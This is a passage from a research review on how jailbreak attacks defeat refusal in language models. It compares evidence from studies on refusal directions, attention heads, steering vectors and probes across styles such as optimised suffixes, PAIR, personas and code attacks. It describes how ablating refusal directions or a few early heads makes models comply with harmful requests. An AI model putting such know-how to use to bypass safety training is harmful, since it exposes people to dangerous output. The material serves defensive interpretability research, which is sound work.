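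Most of the past-tense attack's success also survived the zeroing, which removed about a third of it in Llama and a tenth in Gemma. In a further control, the researchers trained multipliers to rescale the outputs of ten random heads from outside the circuits. This reduced success in Llama from 42% to 25%, a larger drop than zeroing the listed heads had produced. Rescaling the listed heads in the same way reduced it to 13%. The listed heads therefore matter more than others, but intervening on other heads can also weaken the attack.

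Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, compared several attacks on the same heads. They scored each head h by its contribution to the refusal direction r:

s_h = |O_h · r| / ‖r‖

In Llama 2 7B, researchers scored attention heads by how much their output at the last token pushed the model towards refusal. They then added up the scores of the eight highest-scoring heads for plain harmful prompts and for jailbreak prompts. Different attacks weakened different heads. One adaptive attack almost completely bypassed a head that ranked near the top for every plain prompt tested, yet it raised the score of another head. Every attack still lowered the total, so the result can also be used to argue for one shared weakness.

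### Explanations of particular jailbreaks

Studies of a single attack style suggest how the styles might differ. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) examines GCG, the best-known method for finding optimised suffixes, and traces its success to information flowing out of the suffix. This flow is always necessary for the jailbreak and mostly sufficient. The suffixes that work on the widest range of requests dominate the model's processing most strongly.

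The causes of role-play jailbreaks are more complicated. In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) split role-play prompts into a persona, a scenario and a set of closing instructions, then tested all eight combinations with each part included or omitted. A part that had little effect alone could become influential when the others were present.

They also paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and compared the activations. The difference remained strong at the tokens of the request, even when the role-play succeeded, but weakened at the tokens that introduce the answer. When they reversed selected changes at those later tokens, the model refused again.

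This contrast with suffixes is weaker than it may seem, because a suffix can't change the activations at the request either. It comes after the request, and these models process text from left to right. The two styles have different triggers, but in both cases the model may represent the harm at first and lose that representation before it answers.

Kumar and Ahuja explain jailbreaks one prompt at a time. Their method, LOCA, compares a successful jailbreak with the plain request that the model refuses. It uses a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many features that each ideally represent a recognisable concept. At each step, LOCA changes one concept at one token, setting its value in the jailbreak prompt to its value in the plain request. It chooses the change that it estimates will bring the model's first output token closest to a refusal, then recalculates before the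 next change.

Kumar and Ahuja used jailbreaks from the dataset built by Kirch and colleagues. In Llama 3.1 8B, about six changes to the model's internal concepts were enough on average to restore refusal, while two earlier methods generally failed even with 20 changes. One jailbreak used a "developer mode" prompt to ask how to obtain illegal firearms. The model refused after two changes in a middle layer, one strengthening a concept associated with harmful requests and the other weakening a concept associated with harmless requests for code. Kumar and Ahuja infer that the prompt had both hidden the harm and made the request resemble ordinary programming.

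The distinct-weakness view predicts attack-specific ingredients like the programming concept, which a cipher or a poem would have no obvious reason to activate. But the other half of the explanation is the suppression of perceived harm, which Ball and colleagues found across many attack styles. Kumar and Ahuja also caution that their interpretations of early layers are prone to error. In the same case, the last change in an early layer strengthened a concept linked to harmless questions, and they could not explain why this led to a refusal. Their method could be used to test the distinct-weakness view, but that would require comparing explanations systematically across attack styles, which they did not do.

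### More than one direction for refusal

The refusal direction found by Arditi and colleagues is the strongest evidence for a single mechanism, so it matters whether other directions also control refusal. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for them in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. They started with a random direction instead of averaging activations, and adjusted it step by step until adding or removing it affected refusal as the standard direction does, and removing it had little effect on answers to harmless requests.

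They then looked for whole regions of directions that behave this way. A refusal cone of N dimensions is the set

{λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, with every λ_i ≥ 0 and at least one above zero}

where b₁ to b_N are directions at right angles to each other. Every direction in the cone should control refusal, including any mixture of the b's. The λ's cannot be negative, because subtracting one of the b's would work against refusal.

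Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested. In the larger cones, some sampled directions worked much less well than others. Within the Qwen family, larger models supported cones of more dimensions, perhaps because their activations have more room for separate directions.

The directions in a cone could still reflect a single mechanism, even if they are at right angles to each other. Removing one such direction from an activation leaves the component along the other unchanged, but later layers process the altered activation and can mix the two. When the researchers found a refusal direction at right angles to the standard one, removing either of them changed how strongly the other appeared in later layers.

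They therefore defined a stricter test, representational independence. Let x_l be the activation at layer l in a normal run, and let x_l^(−v) be the activation when direction v has been removed throughout the model. Directions u and v are representationally independent if, at every layer in the chosen set,

cos(x_l, u) = cos(x_l^(−v), u) and cos(x_l, v) = cos(x_l^(−u), v)

Here cos is the cosine similarity. Under this condition, removing either direction does not change how closely the activations align with the other. The researchers penalised departures from it during the search, so the directions they found satisfy it only approximately.

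The paper found several such directions in each model. Removing any of the reported directions produced more harmful answers than removing a random one, though each further direction tended to be weaker than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, attack success rose steadily as more directions were removed together, and with four or more removed it was higher than when only the standard refusal direction was removed. This is good evidence that the directions don't all reflect the same mechanism, since removing one mechanism a second time should add little.

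An input can also suppress at least one of these directions. The researchers optimised suffixes to produce a harmful answer and to suppress one independent direction. The suffixes suppressed it and jailbroke the model 36% of the time, about as often as removing the direction directly.

None of this shows that each attack style suppresses a different direction. Wollschläger and colleagues did not measure what role-play, ciphers or changes of tense do to the directions, and the one attack they examined was designed to suppress a particular direction. Ordinary attacks might weaken all the directions together. To link directions to styles, researchers would need to show that role-play mainly suppresses one direction and a cipher mainly suppresses another, and that restoring the first direction stops the role-play attack but not the cipher. The search may also have limited how different the directions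 could be, because the researchers trained every new direction on the same target answers, which they generated using the standard refusal direction.

The directions may instead reflect the reasons for refusing. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* compares 11 sets of requests that a model might decline because they are harmful, lack essential information or ask for something it can't do. Removing the direction for harmful requests left 30% to 50% of some other kinds of refusal in place. Removing one direction built from a mixture of all 11 sets eliminated 70% to 87% of refusals, depending on the model. The directions differ by type of request rather than type of attack, and they have a large component in common.

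### Predictions for overlap, transfer and defence

Suppose that each attack style j has its own gap g_j(P), which is large when safety training prepared the model poorly for request P in that style. The attack succeeds when

g_j(P) > θ_j

where θ_j is the threshold for that style. If the gaps are unrelated, success under one style tells us nothing about success under another. An attack that works on 40% of requests and one that works on 30% should both succeed on about 12% of them (0.4 × 0.3). If both attacks exploited a single weakness and their successes nested perfectly, the figure would be 30%.

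Some requests are easier to jailbreak than others, so real attacks should overlap more than the first figure suggests, even if they exploit separate weaknesses. If the weaknesses are separate, the successes of unrelated styles should show little correlation once researchers control for request difficulty. Closely related styles, such as two simple ciphers, could still succeed on many of the same requests.

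Transfer between models should vary by style. An attack will carry over if the second model has the same gap, which is likely when the two developers use similar training data and unlikely when one has trained specifically against that style. The ranking of the most effective attacks should then differ between models, as it did among the five models Kirch and colleagues tested, though differences in ability could also change the ranking.

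If the weaknesses are distinct, training on one style should protect only against that style and its near relatives, and a detector should do worse on styles missing from its training data. Developers would have to find and repair each gap separately, with no guarantee that they would ever finish. A narrow repair that also stopped unrelated attacks would count against this view, and Park and colleagues report something close to that. The defence they built from the past-tense heads also made suffix and LogiBreak attacks on Llama less successful.

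## The case for many routes to one refusal decision

A third position holds that attacks disrupt different parts of a model but succeed only if they prevent the same final step, the decision to refuse. On this view, a model given a harmful request first identifies what the user wants, then detects that the answer could do harm and, just before it starts writing, decides to refuse. An attack can prevent that decision by interfering at any of these stages.

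Different jailbreaks might affect the same refusal decision in different ways. For example, a cipher might hide the harm in a request, while a persona might only weaken the harm's effect on the decision. This would explain why Ball and colleagues could stop many attack styles with one vector, if the vector acted on the shared decision. It would also explain why the probes that Kirch and colleagues trained failed on unfamiliar attacks, if the probes had learned features of the separate routes.

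### Recognising harm and deciding to refuse

The view holds only if recognizing harm and refusing are separate inside the model. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for them at different tokens. A chatbot's software adds a few fixed tokens after the user's text to mark where the model's turn begins. When the researchers deleted these tokens, models refused the same harmful requests much less often. They suspected that refusal forms partly at the added tokens, after the model has read the whole request.

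They therefore compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last token of the full prompt. At each position they collected one group of harmful requests that the model refused and one group of harmless requests that it answered. They then took the model's mistakes, meaning harmful requests it answered and harmless ones it refused, and checked which group each mistake resembled. For an activation x, the measure was

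cos(x, refused harmful group) − cos(x, answered harmless group)

None of these requests used a jailbreak. At the end of the instruction, the requests that the model mishandled resembled others of the same kind, so a harmful request that it went on to answer still looked harmful. At the end of the prompt, they resembled requests that got the same response, so that harmful request looked harmless.

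The researchers acknowledge that the second result could also have occurred because the model had misjudged the harm by then. To rule this out, they computed a harmfulness direction at the end of the instruction and a refusal direction at the end of the prompt. The two had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 in Llama 2. But adding either one made models refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone could not show that the directions represented different things.

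Zhao and colleagues got round this by appending a question about whether the request could cause harm, and telling the model to reply "Certainly" if it could and "No" if it could not. For harmless requests, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", whereas adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". The first result is more informative because "No" is also a way of refusing, so a direction that only promotes refusal would be expected to leave it in place. The harmfulness direction makes the model refuse ordinary requests but say "Certainly" here, so it must carry something closer to a judgement of harm.

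A longer online summary of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports that the harmfulness direction varies across risk categories, while the refusal direction is more consistent. This is roughly what we'd expect if many judgements feed one decision. The separation also appears in a newer model, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports a cosine similarity of 0.16 between that model's harm direction and its later refusal signal.

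Readings along separate directions can still rise and fall together. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) applied the same method to requests that a model answered or refused, and found that the refusal reading followed the harm reading. Measured in standard deviations across harmless prompts, the refusal reading was 2.5 to 3.1 for answered requests and 6.3 to 8.3 for refused ones. So in many ordinary failures, the model may not properly detect the harm. The separation matters only when the two readings stop moving together, which some jailbreaks appear to cause.

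### Which attacks lower which signal

Zhao and colleagues measured the refusal and harm signals in jailbreaks that used optimised suffixes, persuasion or templates. The refusal signal fell overall, but the harm signal stayed high for some prompts. Persuasion prompts seem to be among them, since a classifier based on the harm signal still recognised 75% of successful persuasion attacks on Qwen2.

*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a more detailed comparison of three styles of successful attack on Llama 3.1 8B. DAN gives the model an unrestricted persona, PAIR uses a second model to reword the request, and CodeAttack hides the request in a programming task. The paper measures the two signals in the prompt and again over the first 32 tokens of the answer.

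| Attack | Harm signal in the prompt | Refusal signal in the prompt | Both signals during the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAN (persona) | High | Low | Strong |
| PAIR (rewording) | Low | High | Strong |
| CodeAttack (code) | Low | Low | Moderate |

The persona and the code attack fit the intermediate view well. The persona breaks the link between recognition and refusal, while the code attack seems to prevent recognition, so refusal never starts. PAIR is a problem for this view because its prompts activated the refusal direction and the model still complied. This result, from Chua and colleagues, doesn't match their claim elsewhere in the paper that successful attacks suppress refusal.

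This result may depend on the choice of layer. The measurements come from layer 27, where the two directions were almost at right angles. Around layer 12 the directions nearly coincided, so measuring there could not have separated the attacks in this way.

The harm and refusal directions do not seem to differ only because the researchers took them from different tokens. At layer 27, each direction taken from the prompt was similar to its counterpart taken from the answer, but the harm and refusal directions remained nearly at right angles to each other.

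Chua and colleagues then fine-tuned the model so that harmful requests would activate both directions together. If an attack suppresses only one direction, the other should now trigger a refusal. PAIR's success rate fell from 47% to 6%, but CodeAttack's fell only from 35% to 29%. The researchers attribute CodeAttack's smaller drop to its prompts barely activating either direction, which leaves the training nothing to strengthen. The contrast suggests that the two attacks interfere in different places, though the training also included ordinary examples of refusal, which may account for some of the improvement.

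The experiment omits optimised suffixes, but Arditi and colleagues had already found one that strongly suppressed the refusal direction in a small Qwen model. The effect of personas on the harm signal is less clear. Ball and colleagues included role-play among the attacks they tested, and successful jailbreaks lowered perceived harm in most of their models.

Part of the disagreement may come from differences between models. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found that adversarial wording affected harm-related features more in Gemma than in Llama. The same attack style could therefore take different routes in different models.

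That study also includes an example of two routes converging. When the researchers added a suffix presenting a harmful request to Gemma as fiction, features linked to refusal weakened sharply. Suppressing the harm features as well then had much less effect than it would have without the suffix, apparently because the fictional framing had already produced most of the same effect.

Preventing a refusal doesn't guarantee harmful help, however, because a model can give an answer that neither refuses nor helps. In the role-play experiments by Chowdhury and colleagues, refusal rates were nearly equal for prompts that combined a persona with a scenario (23.6%) and prompts that combined a scenario with closing instructions (23.7%). But harmful compliance was 50.5% for the first combination and 65.8% for the second, so something besides the refusal decision affects whether an attack succeeds.

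### Attention heads under attack

In *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, Yin, Han and Li (2026) traced the refusal signal back to individual attention heads in Llama 3 8B and Llama 2 7B. They had observed that the middle layers still showed a good deal of refusal-related activity during successful attacks, and wanted to find out which heads an attack disables and which keep this activity going.

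The first step was to find the refusal direction r in a middle layer, using the difference in means. The researchers then worked backwards to find what each earlier head would have to produce to contribute to it. If a head's output o passes through a matrix W on its way into the model's activations, its contribution along r is

(W o) · r = o · (Wᵀ r)

The vector Wᵀ r is therefore the refusal direction as it appears in that head's output. The researchers repeated the calculation layer by layer, which gave every head a direction r_h and, for each prompt, a score o_h · r_h. The method treats the model as a chain of linear steps and leaves out the feed-forward layers.

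Next, they collected scores at the end of the prompt for harmless requests, for harmful requests that the model refused, and for the same harmful requests in a successful attack. They used four styles of attack: an optimised suffix, an evolved template, a long run of example dialogues, and PAIR. About 10,000 attack samples yielded only 176 pairs for Llama 3 and 378 for Llama 2 in which the model refused the plain request and complied with the attack.

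For each head, the researchers compared the distributions of its scores by their overlap:

overlap = ∫ min(p₁(s), p₂(s)) ds

Here p₁ and p₂ are the distributions for two kinds of prompt. The overlap is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they never coincide. Yin and colleagues kept heads whose scores for harmful and harmless requests had an overlap below 0.5, then used the same threshold to check whether an attack changed the scores.

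In Llama 3, 80 of the 416 heads examined responded to harm and remained stable under attack. Another 21 were suppressed heads, whose scores fell, and 17 were strengthened heads, whose scores rose. Llama 2 had 43 stable, 20 suppressed and 19 strengthened heads. More than 60% of the suppressed heads were in the first four layers, while most of the strengthened heads were in layers 5 to 12. Which heads fall into each group depends on the cut-off. In Llama 3, raising it from 0.4 to 0.6 increases the number of suppressed heads from 7 to 45.

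To test whether the suppressed heads matter, the researchers left the attacks out altogether. They took plain harmful requests, which the models almost always refused, and subtracted part of the refusal direction from the output of a growing number of these heads:

o_h ← o_h − 0.8 r_h

Intervening on eight heads raised compliance from about 0% to 95.0% in Llama 3 and 81.6% in Llama 2. Intervening on all the suppressed heads raised it to 99.5% and 83.7%, while the same intervention on random heads gave only 4.0% and 10.2%. This is good evidence that refusal can depend on a few early heads. Yin and colleagues conclude that suppressing these heads is sufficient for a jailbreak, but leave open whether real attacks also work in other ways.

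The evidence about the heads that stay active is weaker. Switching off the strengthened heads during attacks reduced average activity in the middle layers by 18% in Llama 2 and 14% in Llama 3. But the attacks alone had already reduced it by 44% and 28% compared with plain harmful requests, so the remaining signal is well below its normal level.

It is also uncertain what the strengthened heads respond to. When the researchers divided each head's score among the tokens of the prompt, the words of the harmful request affected suppressed and strengthened heads about equally. Almost all the difference came from the wording of the attack, which lowered the scores of suppressed heads by about 1.5 standard deviations and raised those of strengthened heads by about as much. The strengthened heads may therefore be reacting partly to wording typical of jailbreaks rather than to the harm in the request,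 though that could still help detect attacks.

The study pools its four attack styles, which is its main limitation on the question of one weakness or many. A head counts as suppressed if its scores fall across the mixture, even if only some of the styles affect it. The experiment therefore cannot show whether a suffix and a long run of example dialogues disable the same eight heads or different ones. The lists that Park and colleagues made for separate attacks on Llama 3.1 hardly overlapped, but their method tends to remove shared components.

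### How the signals change during an answer

*JailbreakScope* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines the attack styles separately. It covers seven attacks on five models from the Llama and Vicuna families, and looks at both the activations and the components that promote refusal.

They trained probes on activations at the prompt's last token to tell harmful prompts from safe ones, then applied the probes to jailbreaks. The probes classified most attacks as safe in roughly the first ten layers, but later results varied by attack style. In Llama 2 7B, attacks using nested fiction, nested scenarios or encrypted code were classified as safe at every layer. PAIR and AutoDAN's evolved templates were classified as harmful again by the final layers.

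For the components, He and colleagues measured how much each one favoured a refusing word such as "Sorry" over an agreeing word such as "Sure" as the next token:

refusal score = contribution to "Sorry" − contribution to "Sure"

In Llama 2 7B, one attention head in layer 21 contributed most to refusal, and another in layer 26 contributed most to agreement. The table shows how active each head was under each attack. A value of 1 equals the refusal head's average activity on plain harmful requests, or the agreement head's average activity on safe requests. The last column is the agreement head's figure minus the refusal head's.

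| Prompt | Refusal head | Agreement head | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 1.00 | −0.02 | −1.02 |
| Safe request | −0.08 | 1.00 | 1.08 |
| GCG (optimised suffix) | 1.00 | 0.98 | −0.02 |
| PAIR (automated rewriting) | 1.00 | 0.98 | −0.02 |
| AutoDAN (evolved template) | 0.76 | 0.02 | −0.74 |
| GPTFuzz (mutated template) | 0.28 | 0.07 | −0.21 |
| CodeChameleon (encrypted code) | 0.48 | 1.00 | 0.52 |
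| ReNeLLM (nested scenario) | 0.38 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| DeepInception (nested fiction) | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.90 |

These results don't quite support He et al.'s summary that every attack suppresses refusal and boosts agreement. The suffix attack and PAIR left the refusal head fully active and switched on the agreement head, while GPTFuzz did nearly the opposite. In Vicuna 7B, four of the seven attacks left the refusal head at 0.98 or above.

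The balance between the two heads changed more consistently, moving towards agreement under every attack in all five models. If the final decision depends on this balance, an attack can succeed by weakening refusal, strengthening agreement or both. That would be a form of the intermediate view in which attacks need not suppress refusal. It might also explain how PAIR could succeed in the experiment by Chua and colleagues while the refusal signal was still active.

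Attacks that shifted the balance further towards agreement also tended to score as safer on the probes, with correlations between 0.64 and 0.79 in the five models. Some of this correlation comes from the method, since the researchers identified the heads using refusing and agreeing words that they had chosen with the probes.

A single decision before the first token doesn't explain all the results. Under some attacks the model answered directly. In one example with nested fiction, the refusal head showed little activity throughout, and the activations looked like those for a safe request. Under other attacks the model began by refusing. In an AutoDAN example, the refusal head was clearly active at the start and the model apologised, but the activity then faded and the model began to help. The intermediate view can explain this only if the model decides repeatedly as it writes, which is a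 looser sense of "one decision".

### A shared core in different kinds of refusal

If many routes lead to one refusal decision, different reasons for refusing should also lead to it. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* tests this with 11 categories of refusal, which include crime, hate speech, unqualified professional advice, incomplete questions and requests that treat the model as a person. In Gemma 2 9B, the directions for these categories typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 with each other, and a few pairs were nearly orthogonal. Safety refusals resembled each other more than they resembled refusals of incomplete or impossible requests.

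The researchers then added each direction in turn while the model handled 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, chosen so that the unmodified model refused half of each. In Gemma, every direction raised both refusal rates to at least 92%. The results in Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B were similar, except that the direction for incomplete requests had a weaker effect in Llama and almost none in Qwen. All directions will look alike once a model refuses nearly everything, but the researchers saw much the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal at lower strengths.

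The way the model refused did change with the direction. The direction for requests that treat the model as a person made it stress that it was not human, and the one for incomplete questions made it briefly express confusion. Directions from safety refusals made it talk about harm or illegality.

To see why such different directions had the same effect, the researchers decomposed the activations with sparse autoencoders. For each category, they selected features that were active much more often when the model correctly refused than when it correctly answered a harmless request. A small core of features recurred across the categories, while others, such as one for legal disclaimers, appeared in only one or a few. In Gemma, the refusal-related features could largely reconstruct the original directions, with cosine similarities mostly between 0.85 and 0.97.

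Removing directions gave a less uniform result than adding them. In Gemma, removing any one of the 11 directions turned at most 14% of refusals into answers, far fewer than removing the direction built from a mixture of them all. A decision with several inputs might behave this way, because strengthening any one input can be enough to trigger a refusal, but removing one leaves the others in place. If so, an attacker would have to weaken several inputs at once or interfere with what they share.

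These are categories of refusal, though, not attack styles. The researchers selected features from cases where the model behaved correctly, which excluded successful jailbreaks. They also took the features from only the last token before the answer, where the routes should already have met according to the intermediate view. The study supports a shared final stage in refusal, but it doesn't show that role-play and ciphers reach that stage by different paths.

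### What would support or refute the view

The view can be written in the same form as its rivals. Suppose that several earlier signals, such as recognition of harm, feed the decision to refuse. For request P, signal i has strength s_i(P) and weight w_i, and attack style j lowers it by d_ij(P). The attack succeeds when

Σ_i w_i [s_i(P) − d_ij(P)] < θ

If every style lowered the same signal, this would reduce to the shared-weakness view. If each style faced a separate decision with its own threshold, it would be the distinct-weakness view. (To allow for attacks that boost agreement, d_ij can also include a push towards answering.)

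Attacks should then overlap unevenly. Almost any attack should work on requests with a weak total signal. Among other requests, two styles that lower the same earlier signal should share more successes than two that lower different ones, so a cipher should overlap more with a code attack than with a persona. Whether an attack transfers between models should also depend on its route. An attack that works by preventing one model from detecting harm will fail on another that still detects it, even if both models make the final decision in the same way.

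This view differs most from the others in its predictions about repairs inside the model. Restoring the final refusal signal should stop every jailbreak style, while restoring recognition of harm should stop only the styles that had suppressed it. Similarly, training that changes the final stage should protect against a broader range of styles than training that changes an earlier one. A detector that reads the harm signal should catch personas more easily than disguised requests.

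The view could be weakened if a large class of attacks succeeds while the final decision still favours refusal, and PAIR may already be an example. It could also be weakened if there are several final decisions instead of one. The independent refusal directions that Wollschläger and colleagues found suggest this. So do the "hydra" features that *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* credits to Prakash and colleagues (2026), which stay dormant until something suppresses the earlier refusal features.

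The view can also explain almost any result after the fact. If an attack leaves the harm signal intact, proponents can say it acted later, and if the refusal signal is intact too, they can say it boosted agreement. To avoid this, researchers would have to name the stage each attack disrupts before they test a repair. They would also need to identify the final decision without relying on whether the model refused, because otherwise every successful jailbreak would count as having defeated that decision.

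## Whether a common effect on refusal shows a common cause

The best evidence for one shared weakness comes from Ball and colleagues, who subtracted a steering vector built from one attack style and stopped attacks in many others. Kirch and colleagues provide the best evidence for several weaknesses, since the probes they trained on some styles often did no better than guessing on a new one. Both results can be correct, because steering can stop every style even if the styles work differently, and a probe can fail on a new style even if all the styles work the same way.

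### What steering can show

Suppose a model refuses whenever an internal refusal score reaches a threshold θ, and attack style j lowers the score for some request to s_j, which is below θ. A researcher then adds a push of size c towards refusal. The model refuses again if

s_j + c ≥ θ

A push at least as large as the biggest shortfall therefore stops every style. How each attack lowered the score doesn't enter into it.

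Subtracting a jailbreak vector could be a push of this kind. Researchers build the vector by comparing attacked prompts, which the model often answers, with plain ones, which it mostly refuses. The vector therefore probably points partly away from refusal, however the attack worked, and subtracting it pushes the model back toward refusal. Success across jailbreak styles shows that they share a point where an outside push can change the outcome, but it doesn't show that they share a cause.

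Ball and colleagues compared their vectors with random vectors of equal length, which rules out that any vector of that length would stop the attacks. They did not compare them with a plain refusal vector. Researchers could build one from ordinary refused and answered requests, with no jailbreaks, scale it to the length of the jailbreak vector and apply it at the same layer and tokens. If it stopped just as many attacks, the jailbreak vectors would probably work by pushing the model towards refusal. If the jailbreak vectors stopped more, they would have to contain something else that the attack styles share.

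Later studies have come close to this control. In *AlphaSteer*, Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025) added a refusal vector to three models under seven kinds of attack, including optimised suffixes, ciphers, a persona and nested scenarios. They calculated the vector as the difference between the models' mean activations on refused and answered prompts. The table shows results before and after they added it.

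| Model | Attacks stopped | Harmless questions answered | School maths problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% → 100% | 92% → 4% | 81% → 65% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 21% → 100% | 97% → 72% | 96% → 1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 25% → 99% | 82% → 6% | 79% → 0% |

Adding a single vector stopped almost every attack, as the argument above predicts, but it also impaired how the models handled harmless requests. Llama and Gemma refused nearly all the harmless questions, which the test's designers had worded to sound dangerous. Qwen still answered most of them but could no longer do school maths, so the vector may have garbled its answers as well as making it refuse. Sheng and colleagues included this vector only to show why their own, more selective method was needed. They did not compare it with a jailbreak vector of the same size.

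Zhu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Steering via Null-space Projection for Jailbreak Defense in Vision-Language Models*, compared a vector built from jailbreak templates with a refusal vector in models that accept images. The attacks were small changes to an image that make the model more likely to comply. In Qwen2-VL, 67% to 76% of attacks succeeded without a defence, depending on how much the image could change. The range was 65% to 75% with the jailbreak vector and 22% to 53% with the refusal vector. The refusal vector also did better in MiniGPT-4, and the two were about equal in LLaVA. On a separate test of toxic text, the jailbreak vector did better in MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA. Zhu and colleagues compared the vectors as rival defences, do not report matching their sizes, and used only one kind of attack. Ball and colleagues' experiment therefore still lacks a control with vectors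 of equal size and many styles of text attack.

Even that control might not account for every effect. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) found that ordinary steering vectors, which developers use to adjust a model's behaviour, also change how often jailbreaks succeed. Much of this change seems to come from interference with refusal. But removing the refusal component from the vectors only partly restored the model's original safety, so steering can also affect jailbreaks in some other way.

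### Why a probe can fail on a new attack

A probe learns whatever pattern best separates its training examples, which may have little to do with the property researchers want to detect. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, tested this for probes that distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. They trained the probes on last-layer activations from seven models in the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. Accuracy was nearly always above 98% on new prompts from the same datasets, but often fell sharply on other datasets. The accuracy of one probe for Llama 3.1 8B fell from 99.4% to 7.5% on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests.

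Three further experiments looked for the pattern the probes had learned:

- A simple classifier that only counted words and short phrases, with no access to the model, usually scored above 95% on the original datasets.
- The researchers replaced the harmful content of requests but kept the grammar, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. A probe for Llama 3.1 8B still flagged about 79% of these harmless requests as harmful. When they also reworded the requests, it correctly passed 96%.
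- Probes flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions that contain alarming words, such as one about how to "kill" a computer process.

When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models whether requests were safe, the models answered correctly at least 96.5% of the time on every dataset. A probe's failure therefore doesn't show that the model lacks a general representation of harm.

Kirch and colleagues' experiment is less exposed to this problem in one respect. Their probes predicted whether an attack would succeed, not whether a request was harmful, and every request appeared under every attack, so the wording of the requests could not reveal which attack was in use. However, a probe could still identify the attack from the attack's own wording. If one template works on most requests and another on few, a probe can score well by detecting the template and using its success rate. Such a probe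 would have no basis for predicting whether a new template would succeed.

Another difficulty is that few attacks succeeded. The methods' median success rate ranged from 2% to 26% across models. In Llama 3.2 3B, the best method succeeded 42 times, so nine methods could supply at most 378 successful attacks to train a linear probe with 3,072 weights. With so few examples, many different sets of weights can fit the training data equally well but disagree about a new attack.

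Small numbers also make the test scores noisy. Suppose that a held-out attack succeeded on 12 requests and researchers tested the probe on these and 12 failures. The standard error for a probe that only guessed would be

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 24) ≈ 0.10

or about 10 percentage points, so a score of 40% would not be surprising.

A probe can also rank prompts correctly but draw the line between success and failure in the wrong place. Let h be the share of successful attacks that score above the probe's threshold and f the share of failed attacks that do. With equal numbers of each,

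accuracy = (h + 1 − f) / 2

If a new attack style raises every score above the threshold, h and f are both 1 and accuracy is 50%, even if every success still ranks above every failure. Such a shift can explain accuracy near 50%, but not well below it. As long as successes tend to rank higher throughout the range, h is at least as large as f, and accuracy stays at 50% or more, apart from noise. The probes with accuracy clearly below chance are therefore Kirch and colleagues' best evidence, provided they were tested on enough successes.

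The collapse in accuracy that Wang and colleagues found could also be partly a threshold problem. The probe that detected only 7.5% of HarmBench requests correctly classified 94.2% of harmless prompts from another unfamiliar dataset. It labeled almost everything harmless, and we can't tell from accuracy alone whether it still gave the harmful requests higher scores than the harmless ones.

### Harm scores and jailbreak success

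Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) separated these problems in *Measuring the Wrong Thing* by measuring ranking and thresholds independently. They trained a classifier on attention patterns inside Llama 3.1 8B to score how harmful a prompt was. They measured ranking with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen member of one group scores higher than a randomly chosen member of another. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, 0.5 means chance, and below 0.5 means the ranking is reversed.

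On a dataset that included real-world styles of jailbreak, the score's AUROC for telling harmful prompts from harmless ones fell from 0.985 to 0.850. Its F1 at the original threshold fell much further, from 0.925 to 0.559. F1 combines the share of harmful prompts caught with the share of flags that are correct. Recalibrating the score on the original data raised F1 to 0.667, close to the 0.678 possible with the best threshold. Part of the apparent failure therefore came from where the threshold was set.

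The ranking could fail as well. When Luo and colleagues encoded only the harmful prompts, the score separated them from harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.89, but the AUROC fell to about 0.5 when they encoded both groups. The classifier had apparently been relying on the encoding to separate them.

Their main experiment tested whether a harm score can predict which jailbreaks succeed. They took 100 harmful requests, placed each in a template from one of five jailbreak families, and gave them to Llama. The rate of harmful answers rose from 5% for the plain requests to 27% with the templates. Among the 100 attacked prompts, the AUROC for success was 0.220, so successful attacks usually had lower harm scores than failed ones. This fits the idea that lowering perceived harm helps a jailbreak succeed. But successful plain requests also tended to have lower scores than failed ones, though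 only five succeeded. The model may therefore represent some requests as less harmful even without a template.

The AUROC was about 0.2 for optimised suffixes and AutoDAN's evolved templates. It was 0.48 for PAIR and for long runs of example dialogues, so the harm score hardly distinguished their successes from their failures. PAIR might still lower perceived harm, if it does so equally when it succeeds and when it fails.

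Luo and colleagues then trained a new classifier on the same internal features to predict success. Its AUROC was 0.875 on a family of templates left out of training. Kirch and colleagues had found poor transfer in the same model, but the two results are not directly comparable. AUROC does not depend on a threshold, and the five families were all templates, so they were more alike than a cipher and a suffix. Three of the families also had only two successes. Luo and colleagues make no claim about transfer between very different kinds of attack, but their result shows that some information about success can carry over to an unfamiliar template.

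### A test that could separate the causes

Researchers can test whether an internal change is sufficient for compliance by making the change directly, without an attack, and checking whether the model complies. They can test whether the change is necessary for an attack by preventing it and checking whether the attack fails. Neither result alone shows that two attack styles share a cause. Several unrelated changes could each be sufficient, and a change could be necessary for every style only because it is the last step before compliance, even if each style causes it in a different way.

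How researchers prevent the change matters too. In the many-routes model, attack style j lowers signal i by d_ij, and the signal has weight w_i in the decision to refuse. Returning the signal to its level for the plain request adds

w_i × d_ij

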